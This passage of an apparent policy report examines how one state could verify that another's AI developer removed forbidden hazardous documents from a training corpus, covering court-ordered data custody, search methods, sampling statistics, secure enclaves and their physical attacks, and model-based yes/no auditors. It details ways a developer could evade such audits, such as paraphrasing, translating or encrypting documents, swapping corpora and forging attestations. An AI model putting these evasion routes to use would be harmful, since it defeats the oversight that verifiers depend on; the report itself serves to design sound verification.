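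In both accounts, the training data remained intact. The plaintiffs lost their own work because it was stored on a machine their opponent controlled. Custody therefore has to cover the search program, its logs and its results as well as the corpus. B could ask the custodian to keep a signed copy of each result, with a fingerprint of the program that produced it.

Since then, courts have sometimes gone beyond supervised viewing. *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), an article by the law firm Debevoise, describes a California order requiring OpenAI to hand over one complete dataset under a security protocol filed under seal. The court let OpenAI keep the dataset's size confidential.

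Most of the later New York orders concern ChatGPT's conversations, and they show how a court can change a custodian's duties. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested deletion or privacy law might require it. OpenAI told users it would keep these conversations in a separate system open only to a small, audited team of its staff. This arrangement amounts to a sealed copy with the developer as custodian. The parties ended the continuing duty that October through the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). A custodian that had promised A to destroy its copy on a fixed date could receive a similar order from a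 court in its own country.

In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say that OpenAI broke the preservation order. They write that it kept deleting conversations, including some of the 20 million the parties had selected as a sample, and replaced them with others. OpenAI made more than 19 billion redactions to the sample before delivering it, and the motion quotes Judge Wang calling the result "unusable". This is a reason for the parties to an audit of A's corpus to fingerprint a sample as soon as they draw it, and to agree on the redactions beforehand.

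In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it did "not currently have tools to search" the training datasets efficiently, which was one reason the plaintiffs were sent to search for themselves. The News Plaintiffs' most serious allegation is that OpenAI had already run such searches for their articles. They say they learned the full story only in April 2026, after Judge Wang ordered an OpenAI witness to testify again. Much of the supporting evidence is redacted in the public version of the motion. OpenAI disputes the charges, and MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that the company defended the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it had spent on the process.

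Whoever is right, the plaintiffs had a judge who could order a witness back to answer questions. B has no such judge, so it should not have to rely on the developer's word about which searches are possible. The custodian needs enough access to test B's search program on the real corpus before the two states agree on which questions an audit can cover.

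## Searching a corpus the verifier cannot see

The most developed way to search a corpus that the verifier cannot see is OpenMined's remote code execution, in which the verifier tests a program on mock data and the developer then reviews it and runs it on the real corpus. OpenMined built this method into PySyft, a free software library. OpenMined's *llm-training-data-eval* (2024), a worked example with code, uses two unconnected servers. The verifier can access the "low side", which holds only mock data. The "high side" is inside the developer's network and holds the real corpus.

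B's analysts would write their program on the low side and submit it. The developer's staff would read the code and approve it, ask for changes or refuse. They would run approved code on the high side and inspect the result before forwarding it to B. The developer could therefore block an audit before or after the search.

With a fixed search box, the developer would not have to read code but would decide which questions B can ask. *OpenMined*, a page on the UK government's website, gives this as a reason for letting outsiders write their own programs. It adds that the Dailymotion trial, which ended in November 2023, also covered LinkedIn and involved four researchers. The first researcher compiled basic statistics so that the others could plan their projects. PySyft added noise to every answer and enforced a limit that the company had set. The page concludes that privacy, security and intellectual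 property are no longer legitimate barriers to outside oversight. That is too optimistic for B, which still has to hide its hazard list from the developer.

### The EleutherAI and OpenMined test

On 31 October 2024, OpenMined published a test of this method on training data for a language model. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, acted as the developer and hosted the data. According to OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data*, the corpus had over 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text, and the UK AI Safety Institute supplied a private collection rich in sensitive information about three biological agents, which stood in for more dangerous pathogens. The three were *Bacillus subtilis* (a soil bacterium), the influenza virus, and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which is harmless in most adults.

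The evaluator used TF-IDF, a keyword search that scores a document higher the more often it contains the search term and the rarer that term is in the corpus. The usual formula multiplies the number of occurrences by the logarithm of the ratio of total documents to documents containing the term. A word in every document scores zero, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. A word in 20 of 200,000 documents gets a weight of about 9.

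*Precision* is the share of flagged documents that are relevant, and *recall* is the share of relevant documents that the search flags. The precision and recall below are the published figures. The counts are rough, because they come from rounded percentages:

| Search term | Documents flagged | Precision | Recall | Relevant documents missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| subtilis | about 20 | 0.79 | 0.79 | about 4 |
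| RSV | about 60 | 0.11 | 0.60 | about 4 |
| influenza | about 60 | 0.21 | 0.57 | about 10 |

The published account mentions roughly 60 flagged documents but does not say whether that is the total. It suggests that "subtilis" did best because people write the name in fewer ways. Many of the missed documents concerned products and reagents. EleutherAI inspected the flagged documents and gave the evaluator only a summary.

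The test met its goal of giving a yes-or-no answer on whether the corpus contained information about each agent. But the evaluator could not confirm that EleutherAI had run the program as written, or on the promised data. Both organisations list such verification as future work. Beers and Toner likewise say that future versions of the software could add protection against owners who delete records or swap the audited model.

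The good recall figures also depended on knowing which documents were dangerous. B would not know this about A's corpus, which is 50,000 times larger and has a much smaller share of relevant documents. In the RSV search, about 53 of 200,000 documents were false alarms. At the same rate, a search of 10 billion documents would produce about 2.7 million false alarms. If it also found 600 of the 1,000 forbidden documents, only about one flagged document in 4,500 would be a real violation. One person checking a document a minute around the clock would need about five years to review them all.

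### What each kind of query finds

B can choose among several kinds of search. Suppose a forbidden protocol contains the line "heat the mixture to 60 degrees for two hours". A developer could hide it by paraphrasing it as "keep it at 60 °C for 120 minutes", translating it into Thai, or encrypting the file.

An **exact fingerprint** search hashes every document in the corpus and compares the hashes with those of B's forbidden documents. It practically never raises a false alarm, but it misses a forbidden document if even one comma has been changed.

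A **word-sequence index** finds copied phrases inside longer documents. In its simplest form, it is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. The sorting groups all occurrences of a phrase together, so a program can find them without reading the rest of the corpus. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, use a compressed version that is 44 percent the size of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine and estimate that 75 such machines would have needed 19 hours. At that rate, 75 machines would index A's 60 terabytes in about a day. Counting the occurrences of a short phrase took under half a second, and counting those of a 1,000-character phrase took up to 25 seconds.

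Such an index finds only exact matches, but B can still detect a passage with small edits by cutting it into overlapping pieces and searching for each one. Xu and colleagues cut test questions into 50-character pieces and call a question "dirty" if at least 80 percent of its pieces appear in the corpus, and "suspicious" if at least 20 percent but fewer than 80 percent do. A developer who changed a word in every line would still defeat this method.

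B can use a **membership filter** to check whether a passage is in the corpus, and the filter doesn't store the text. In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) build one from a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. For every 50-character piece of the corpus, several hash functions each pick a position in the row, and the program sets those bits to 1. To test a new piece, the program looks up its positions. If any bit is 0, the piece was never added to the filter. If all are 1, it probably was, although other pieces may have set the same bits. Their filter gives such a false match for about one in 1,000 pieces that were never added.

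The filter takes up about 3 percent as much space as the data, or roughly 2 terabytes for A's corpus. To save space, Marone and Van Durme store only non-overlapping 50-character pieces. The filter can therefore miss a short string that straddles a boundary, but a copied passage of at least 99 characters always contains one complete stored piece. The search also looks for chains of matches exactly 50 characters apart, which rarely occur by chance. Marone and Van Durme tested new newspaper articles against an older corpus and found isolated matches but no chains.

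Researchers still use this tool. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) applied it to a large collection of computer code to find out whether models had seen faulty or corrected versions of the same lines. It would appeal to B because the developer could hand over the filter and B could search it privately, without showing anyone the hazard list. But B could also use the filter to test any other guess about the corpus, which A would dislike. B would also need proof that the developer had built the filter from the whole corpus.

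A **keyword search** can still find some reworded text, since a paraphrased protocol will often name the same substances. Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, show that it works at nearly the scale of A's corpus. They indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, an open family of Swiss models, with less than 0.1 percent of the computing power that the training took. They searched for 17 chemical terms from a book on chemical weapons. Almost 3 million English documents contained at least one of the terms, but the matches were mostly common substances such as glycerine in harmless contexts. Some rare terms with a clear link to chemical weapons appeared in substantial numbers in other languages, so an English list would have missed them.

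**Meaning-based search** uses a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program also embeds B's passages, and the search returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to theirs. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used this method to search the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates" of test questions, which pose essentially the same task in different words. An AI model then judged a sample of the closest matches.

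Their results show that exact matching handles rewording poorly. They applied the filters that several AI companies have described, along with some standard methods, to the duplicates they had found. No single method removed more than 6.5 percent. All of them together removed about 11 percent of the duplicates of competition problems and 0.6 percent of the duplicates of simple programming exercises. Exact matching might do somewhat better on a lightly reworded protocol, because semantic duplicates can differ from the original more than paraphrases do.

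Meaning-based search also misses duplicates. The AI judge recognised at least 96 percent of the close duplicates, but it missed 16.5 percent of the looser matches for the exercises and 30.4 percent of those for the competition problems. It checked only documents in the closest 0.1 percent, so nobody knows how many duplicates the embeddings missed. The method also needs a lot of computation. Embedding 260 gigabytes took eight of Nvidia's H100 chips about two days, so A's corpus would take 1,000 such chips nearly four days.

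A **classifier** is a program trained on labelled examples to recognise a kind of document, so B wouldn't need a sample of every forbidden passage. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) saved computation by first running a keyword search and passing a document to the classifier only if it contained at least two listed terms, as about 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training data did. The whole run took a day and a half on 80 H100s, and the classifier used 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same work, puts the corpus at over 400 million documents and the keyword list at about 6,000 terms. A's corpus has up to 25 times as many documents, so a similar scan would take up to about three days on 1,000 chips.

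Classifiers can raise many false alarms. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) rechecked 975 documents that its classifier had rated as severely harmful and confirmed only 2.7 percent. The others included safety data sheets, computer code and spam. A short forbidden passage inside a long, harmless document is especially hard to catch. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that models can learn from such passages, and that a classifier judging whole documents has to flag a lot of harmless text to find them.

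The three disguises affect these searches as follows:

| Query | Paraphrase | Translation | Encrypted file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fingerprint | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Word-sequence index | Finds only phrases left unchanged | Misses it | Misses it |
| Membership filter | Finds only long stretches left unchanged | Misses it | Misses it |
| Keywords | Finds it if the key terms remain | Needs terms in that language | Misses it |
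| Meaning-based search | Often finds it | Often finds it if the program handles both languages | Misses it |
| Classifier | Often finds it | Depends on the languages in its training | Misses it |

Translation is a practical problem because models can learn a fact in one language and use it in another. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) notes that simple text matching can miss translated test questions, which can still raise a model's scores. B could translate its list into every major language, or the custodian's software could translate the corpus, though translating 15 trillion tokens would take far more computation than searching them.

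A well-encrypted file looks like random noise, so neither a search program nor a model can learn anything from it. The developer would have to decrypt it shortly before training, so B should search the text in the form in which it enters the model and treat any document the software can't read as a failure. Simple codes, such as shifting every letter by three places, are more dangerous because a large model might learn to read them. The search program should try decoding the common ones.

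### Sampling or a full scan

The demanding searches would take much less work if B could run them on a random sample. By the sampling formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, a sample of about *n* = 3/*f* documents has a 95 percent chance of including at least one violation, where *f* is the small share of documents that violate the agreement.

Sampling works well for common material. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 items in the training data they studied were semantic duplicates of test questions, so a sample of 7,500 items would very probably include at least one. B would need about 30 million samples to be as likely to find one of the 1,000 forbidden documents in A's corpus.

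Thirty million documents are far too many for people to read, but software could search them. They make up only 0.3 percent of the corpus, or about 180 gigabytes, which is less than Spiesberger and colleagues embedded in two days. However, the sample would contain only about three forbidden documents on average, and the search program has to recognise at least one. With a recall of 0.57, B would need to sample about 53 million documents for the same 95 percent chance of finding one. At the false-alarm rate of the RSV search, the program would also flag about 14,000 harmless documents, which someone would have to check.

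The developer can also hide less. If the sample covers a share *s* of the corpus, each forbidden document escapes with probability 1 − *s*, and all *m* of them escape with probability (1 − *s*)^*m*. A 95 percent chance of catching at least one then requires:

| Forbidden documents in the corpus | Documents B must sample | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 million | 0.3% |
| 100 | 295 million | 3% |
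| 10 | 2.6 billion | 26% |
| 1 | 9.5 billion | 95% |

A developer could fit the most important protocols into ten long documents, and B would then have to search a quarter of the corpus. B needs a full scan if the agreement forbids even a handful of documents, or if B wants every forbidden document removed before training. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues also say that samples are useful for exploring a corpus but that a safety guarantee requires full coverage.

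A full scan with keywords and a small classifier takes so little compute compared with training that B has little reason to accept less. Samples are more useful for methods that are too slow to run on the whole corpus. B could scan everything with the fast search, then apply the best available method to a sample of 30 million documents that the fast search had not flagged. A find there would reveal both a violation and how the fast search had missed it.

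### Why a "no" is weaker than a "yes"

If the search reports a match, someone can read the document to check it. A single forbidden protocol proves the violation, even if the search missed many others or returned many false matches. If the search reports nothing, B has no document to check, so the result is only as reliable as the hazard list, the program, the machine that ran it and the corpus it searched.

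A "no" should reassure B more when the search was more likely to catch a violation. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the developer kept the protocols. If a search that would find them half the time finds nothing, that chance falls to 11 percent. If the search would find them 95 percent of the time, it falls to about 1 percent.

Recall alone doesn't determine the chance that a search will find at least one forbidden document, because its misses may not be independent. If they were, a search with a recall of 0.57 would be almost certain to find at least one of 1,000 forbidden documents. But a developer who translates one protocol into a language the program can't read will probably translate them all, and the program will then miss all 1,000.

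Even an honest developer can be wrong when it says that its training data do not contain a particular text. The Olmo 3 team had filtered its data to remove test questions, yet Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of one reasoning test in one of its training sets. The team has since corrected the error, which outsiders could discover only because Olmo's training data are public.

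### Measuring misses with planted documents

B can estimate how much its search program misses by planting test documents. The custodian first checks the corpus against the published root. It then adds the test documents to the copy that the program will search, runs the program, and counts how many of them the program reports. The developer never trains on these additions. They should use harmless stand-ins, like the soil bacterium in the EleutherAI test, so that a leak does no damage.

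The sampling formula also gives the number of documents B needs to plant. If the search missed 1 percent of such documents, it would find all 300 planted ones only about 5 percent of the time, so a perfect score lets B say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 percent. This holds only for the kind of document B planted, so B needs 300 paraphrases, 300 translations into each language that matters, and 300 passages buried in long documents.

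Checking the documents that a search flags can't replace this test. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* acknowledges that its audit looked only at documents the classifier had rated as harmful, so it measures false alarms but not harmful documents that the classifier rated as safe.

Anthropic used a related method when it built a classifier for nuclear weapons questions with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Because the agency could not share classified information and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, Anthropic wrote hundreds of artificial questions, some concerning and some harmless, and the agency checked that the classifier had sorted them correctly.

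Tests on artificial documents can, however, overstate how well a search works on real ones. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested several ways for Anthropic to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On documents written by an AI model, a large model given written instructions did best, scoring 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. A much smaller classifier scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it to check what the small one had flagged. Models trained on data filtered with both knew slightly more about such weapons than models trained on unfiltered data, while filtering with the small classifier alone reduced that knowledge. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

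B can reduce this problem by running its test documents through the same cleaning and rewriting steps the developer applied to the rest of the corpus, but it still can't test for disguises it hasn't thought of.

Planted documents can also show whether anyone ran the search, since a developer who skipped it would not report them. But a developer that controls the machine can compare every file with its stored commitments, pick out the additions within hours, and report exactly those without running the search. The test therefore works only on a machine that the developer can't inspect while the search runs.

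## Secure enclaves as a substitute for a trusted person

Chip makers designed secure enclaves so that a machine's owner cannot read the data a program is working on or change the program unnoticed. If that protection holds, A and B do not need a person whom both trust with their secrets. Inside the enclave, a program that both sides have approved compares the corpus with the hazard list and outputs only the agreed answer.

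Most enclaves run in the cloud, on computers the customer does not own. On an ordinary cloud server, the *hypervisor* (the software that divides one computer among several customers) can read and alter everything in a customer's memory. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, point out that cloud companies respond with background checks and access logs, which restrain employees but do not limit what the hypervisor can do. An enclave removes most of the hypervisor's ability to read and alter the customer's memory.

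### From a key in the chip to a signed report

At the factory, the maker burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that everything else fails if the numbers leak or the maker mishandles the keys it uses to sign certificates.

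Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt whatever the enclave writes to main memory, so the rest of the computer can read only scrambled data. In AMD's version, the hardware also detects attempts to replace a piece of memory or restore an older copy of it. The operator can still switch the machine off.

B also needs to know which program is running. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before starting it, from the firmware through the operating system to the search program. This is called *measurement*. The chip then signs a report containing the hashes, called the *attestation*. The report also contains a random number that B just sent, which shows that the report is new, and a public key that the enclave just created. B can encrypt its data with that key so that only this enclave can decrypt it.

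B can't work out what a program does from its hash. The programmers therefore publish the source code and make the build *reproducible*, so that anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file. B's engineers can read the code, compile it and compute the hash to expect. One honest outsider who gets a different hash can expose a substitution. B releases its data only if every hash in the report matches.

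Reproducible builds do not cover the lowest layers, such as the firmware of the chip's security processor, because chipmakers keep that code secret. Trask, Messing and colleagues say two things limit the risk. Every customer gets the same firmware, so an operator can't prepare a special version for one victim. A verifier can also reject old versions with known flaws.

The chip's measurement can also be incomplete. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) cites an audit of WhatsApp's enclave design by the security firm Trail of Bits. Much of that audit concerned settings that affect how the software behaves but that the measurement might leave out. In an audit of A's corpus, an unmeasured setting could make the search program skip a folder, and every hash would still match. A match also doesn't show that the code is good, because the chip will sign the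 hash of an approved program even if it contains a backdoor that nobody noticed.

### Searching A's corpus in an enclave

Suppose the machine is in A's data centre, because A, the developer, will not let the corpus leave. A and B agree on the source code of a search program, which both can read, while B keeps its list of hazardous passages in a separate encrypted file. Engineers on both sides build the program and get the same hash. B sends the enclave a random number, checks the attestation that comes back, and encrypts the list with the enclave's key. A makes the same checks before loading the corpus.

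The enclave cannot hold 60 terabytes in memory, so the developer feeds it the documents from disk in a fixed order. The program reads each document with its random string, computes the commitment for the Merkle tree, searches the text and deletes its copy. The program has to hash and search the same copy, because if it hashed the whole corpus first and read it again for the search, the developer could replace the 1,000 forbidden documents on the disk in between.

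At the end, the program compares the resulting root with the one the developer published when it trained the model. If the roots differ, the program reports that it received the wrong corpus. If they match, it reports whether it found a forbidden passage. It signs the answer together with the root, its own hash and a hash of B's list. Then it erases its memory and stops.

B sends its list again for every run, so the developer can't repeat the search on altered corpora to find out which documents triggered a match. The developer can still cut the power before an answer appears. The agreement should therefore count a missing answer as an unfinished audit that the developer has to repeat under observation.

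The closest published test on a dataset is in *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026). *PAL\*M* used an enclave on an Intel processor to compute statistics about BookCorpus, a text collection of 74 million records, and to sign the result together with a hash of the data. Hashing the roughly 5.5 gigabytes of data in one piece took three seconds of a run of more than five and a half hours. At that rate, hashing A's corpus would take about nine hours.

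When the data stayed on disk, a program might read the records in any order, so Chantasantitam and colleagues needed a slower hash that gives the same result regardless of order. The run then took 577 minutes instead of 332. The slower hash took about 2.5 milliseconds per record. At that rate, hashing a corpus of 10 billion documents would take one processor core about 290 days. B's program can use the faster hash because it reads every document once, in a fixed order.

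The enclave itself also slows the work. The reports on OpenMined's two pilots, described below, both cite Nvidia's figure of less than 5 percent. However, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that the slowdown can be substantial when a program handles a lot of data, as a corpus search does, because the machine must encrypt everything that goes in and out. Even if the enclave doubled the time for a simple pass through the corpus, the audit would take days, and B needs only one audit per model.

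Searching by meaning takes more computation, and by the earlier estimate it would occupy 1,000 H100 chips for nearly four days. Nvidia supports enclaves that span up to eight of its newer Blackwell chips, so a cluster of 1,000 would need at least 125 enclaves, each with its own attestation. The enclaves could work separately because the program can process each document independently.

Encryption doesn't hide how long each step takes, and Asad and colleagues list timing among the leaks that AMD's design does not rule out. The developer supplies the documents, so it could time the program on each one. If the program ran an extra check whenever a passage resembled an entry in B's list, the developer would learn which of its documents B was looking for. The program therefore has to spend the same time on every document of a given length, allowing for the extra check even when it isn't needed,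 which slows the whole search.

Unlike a custodian with a readable copy, an enclave also can't settle a dispute over a match. An AI model inside the enclave could make a first judgement, but if the developer contests it, people will have to read the passage.

### The two pilots

In 2024 OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tested whether two organisations could use an enclave together. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model, in place of its own models, and the institute supplied five rows of the biology dataset CAMEL-bio in place of its confidential tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100.

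The pilot followed OpenMined's mock-data method, except that both sides supplied mock versions and both had to approve the program before the real model and data went into the enclave. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds for the transfer, the computation and the return of the result. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. Participants found the technical detail hard to understand and asked for something like the padlock icon in a web browser.

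*Double Blind Evals* describes a pilot in which Google DeepMind loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model, into an enclave on Google's cloud with an Intel processor and an H100. The test prompts were secret. They came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI, a nonprofit institute for AI auditing, encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's outputs and judged them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also tested the model with its own private prompts. The paper doesn't report the number of prompts, the scores or the running time.

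The design lets each side hide part of its code from the other. The hidden part may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Google could not meet this condition because rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering. Some of the code therefore ran without anyone outside Google inspecting it or checking it against the list, which AVERI knew and accepted.

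Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the operating system build, because it requires private signing keys. The source code is open, however, and an external party has validated the build process. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, and Google also owned the model and operated the cloud. The paper, many of whose authors work at Google, describes the protection as a cryptographic guarantee. That is too strong for this run, because AVERI had to trust Google not to have written code that copied its prompts.

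Both pilots tested models, but most of the procedure would also work for a corpus. B's hazard list is much like a file of private prompts, and A and B would approve the program and check the attestation in the same way. A corpus search also avoids the problem of Gemini's secret code, because A's developer contributes only data and both sides can inspect the entire program.

The answer is harder to handle because B can't receive the matching passages, which belong to A. AVERI received Gemini's outputs and judged them itself, but here the program has to determine on its own what counts as a match. The amount of data is also far larger than in any of the pilots.

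Searching a dataset inside an enclave does not prove that a particular model was trained on it. Chantasantitam and colleagues offer a partial solution to this problem, called binding. Their system can sign a statement that a particular model was trained on a particular dataset, provided the training takes place inside the enclave. They trained GPT-2 this way on one H100, and recording the data made the run about 6 percent longer. They leave training on many machines to future work, though training a large model takes thousands of chips.

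A signed record of one training run would not show that no other run took place. As Gloria Z points out, the operator can start a second virtual machine beside the one that B has checked, and neither contains any information about the other. She estimates that 1 percent of a 10,000-chip data centre could, in about 100 days, reach the strict limit on training in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty.

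In both pilots, human work took more time than computation. Trask, Messing and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing cost. Review would take A and B much longer than it took AVERI and Google, because each state would have to look for flaws the other had planted. The states could make review easier by keeping the program short, since a simple text search needs far less code than Gemini does.

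### When the operator is a state

Trask, Messing and colleagues claim that the operator of the computer and the maker of the chip would have to collude to break an enclave's protection. They do not claim that enclaves remove the need for trust. A company that rents a cloud server can usually accept the risk of collusion, since the cloud provider and the chip maker would both lose customers if anyone found out. A state that operates the computer is not deterred in the same way.

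All the enclaves in the two pilots ran on chips from American firms. If China agreed to an audit on the same hardware, it would be running its rival's chips in its own data centre. Collusion between the operator and the chipmaker then looks unlikely from the American side, because China would struggle to persuade an American company to help it deceive the US government.

A has to worry that the chip maker might help B. B's government could order the chip maker to build in a hidden way to read the enclave's memory, or to hand over its certification keys. Gloria Z notes that anyone who can certify a key can produce valid attestations for any program without having the chip.

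A dispute over Nvidia's chips shows that states have such fears. CPO Magazine reports accusations that the chips contain a backdoor, as well as an American bill to require location tracking in export-controlled AI chips. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* reports that the company told the Chinese authorities its chips contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. Nvidia also opposes laws that would require such features. Its denial may well be true, but A would have no way to check it.

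A can limit the damage because the machine stands in its own building. It can disconnect the machine from every network and let out only the short signed answer. A malicious chip might hide a few stolen bytes in the random-looking digits of a signature, but it couldn't send out 60 terabytes that way. The balance of risks depends on where the machine stands and who made its chips:

| Machine stands in | Chips come from | Main danger to B | Main danger to A |
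|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A reads the hazard list and forges the answer | Little |
| A | B | A breaks into the chip by physical means | A hidden function in the chip, though A controls what leaves the building |
| B | A | A hidden function in the chip, though B controls what leaves the building | B breaks into the chip and copies the corpus |
| B | B | Little | B reads the whole corpus |

The audit is fairest when the operator and the chip maker are on opposite sides. Two arrangements meet this condition, and A will prefer the one that keeps the corpus in A. B might ask for a second run on chips made in A, since a cheater would then have to corrupt both machines to hide a violation. But the second run would put B's hazard list on a chip that A had designed, so B would risk exposing its own secrets to gain confidence in the answer.

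### Physical access

When the machine is A's and the chips are B's, B mainly worries that A will attack the hardware. In 2025, several university teams showed that a person with physical access to a server could defeat its enclave protections, putting secrets such as attestation signing keys at risk. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* quotes a report that entire industries, including finance and defence contractors, rely on secure enclaves.

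With such a key, A could imitate an enclave using an ordinary program that sends B a valid attestation, receives the hazard list in readable form and returns a signed "no match". A would not need the chip maker's help, so even if the premise about collusion were true, B would reveal its list and receive an answer it could not rely on.

The manufacturers replied that they had never promised to stop physical attacks. Intel said the first findings were outside the scope of its protection, as it had stated in 2021, and did not plan to list them in the public register of vulnerabilities. It advised anyone who relies on an enclave to check how well the machine is physically protected. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept to this position after a further finding in October. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats physical attacks as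 out of scope and announces no plans for a fix.

These notices contradict a claim in RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a security guide that repeats a vendor's description of enclaves as "tamper-proof against physical access". Asad and colleagues, who work for a company that specialises in this technology, think the attacks confirm that the makers were right to leave physical security to whoever hosts the machine. That position makes sense for cloud customers, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist such attacks better. But here A is the likely attacker, and it employs the guards at its own data centre.

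AMD's current firmware checks for one kind of tampering when the machine starts and includes the result in the attestation, and some newer Intel processors have a stronger mode of memory protection. But *TEE Anchor* traces two of the physical attacks largely to the way today's chips encrypt memory, which chip makers can change only in new hardware. Attackers can also exploit firmware flaws. Asad and colleagues cite researchers who combined such flaws in an early generation of AMD's enclaves to obtain a root secret that let them forge attestations.

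B can reduce the danger by accepting attestations from only one known machine. The two states could pick a server at random from a shipment, record the identity of its chips, and watch it together until the audit ends. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes a larger version, in which attestation covers an entire data centre and outsiders have access to tamper-evident cameras and door records. He intends it for international agreements, but says they can't refer to such a system until someone writes precise standards for it.

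People would still have to guard the enclave, but their job would be easier than that of a custodian who holds the corpus. They would never see the data, and they would need to watch the machine only from the day the two states choose it until the search finishes. The keys that protected B's list and the documents in memory disappear when the enclave stops, so a later theft of the chip's signing key should not expose either. B only has to refuse further attestations from that chip.

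### Can anyone inspect the chips?

Gloria Z concludes that the biggest problem is hardware auditability, because outsiders can't check whether a chip does what its maker claims. She summarizes her opponents' view as "SGX is broken; you can't trust Intel" (SGX is Intel's older enclave technology). They think an enclave cannot work under an international treaty, where the audited party holds the chips and has access to a state's laboratories.

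She accepts most of their evidence. She considers some physical attacks relatively easy for a state, and thinks relying only on chip makers from one country is likely unacceptable. But she doesn't conclude that the approach is hopeless, because complex systems always have bugs and years of hostile testing can remove them. She also expects commercial demand to fund much of this work, since Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use enclaves to offer AI services that keep users' data private from the companies.

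The commercial argument is weaker than she suggests. She concedes in her post that a company gains little by protecting its product against the most extreme adversaries, and the replies from Intel and AMD are consistent with this. Their customers want protection from a dishonest system administrator, whereas A and B need protection from each other's governments, which customers have so far not paid for.

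Gloria Z's stronger argument is for open hardware. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for the security-critical parts of a chip, and some commercial products, including Chromebooks, already use them. With an open design, engineers from A and B could look for backdoors themselves. They would still have to trust the factory, because they can't tell from a published design what the manufacturer etched into the silicon. Gloria Z points out that if they sent an auditor to the factory, they would have to trust the auditor instead. She also hasn't settled who should create and certify the keys. One possibility is to derive each key from tiny physical irregularities in the chip, so that nobody at the factory has to choose it.

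A corpus audit requires less of the hardware than the uses she has in mind. Monitoring every AI chip in a country would require chipmakers to redesign their most advanced products. A keyword search of A's corpus could run on a few dozen ordinary processors, so the two states could use an older, simpler chip whose design both had examined. They would still have to agree on whose factory should make it.

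## An AI auditor that answers only yes or no

A search program in an enclave has to decide whether a passage is a forbidden protocol, because nobody else may see the passage. A language model could make that decision. A and B would agree on a model and a *prompt* (its written instructions) and load both into an enclave. The model would read the private data and answer agreed questions, while a filter blocked any output except "yes" or "no". The enclave would then erase everything the model had read.

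A fixed search program looks for features that its programmers thought of beforehand. A model can judge meaning, so it can recognise a reworded step or detect that a series of quiz questions adds up to a procedure. But engineers can read a fixed program and work out what it will do with any document. They can't do this with a model, which may misjudge a document or be misled by it.

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* that a capable model can take the place of a trusted third party. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores its customers' data insecurely. Both sides approve the model and the prompt, then the model reads the company's code and database and outputs only "YES" or "NO". This question is too vague for cryptographic methods, which need it written as an exact calculation.

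Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions for their proposal. The model must keep nothing from one session to the next, information must leave only by the agreed route, and the model must be trustworthy and good enough for the task. They admit that all three are only partly achievable. For instance, they write that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips have no mechanism to guarantee erasure, so the operator would have to switch them off and on again.

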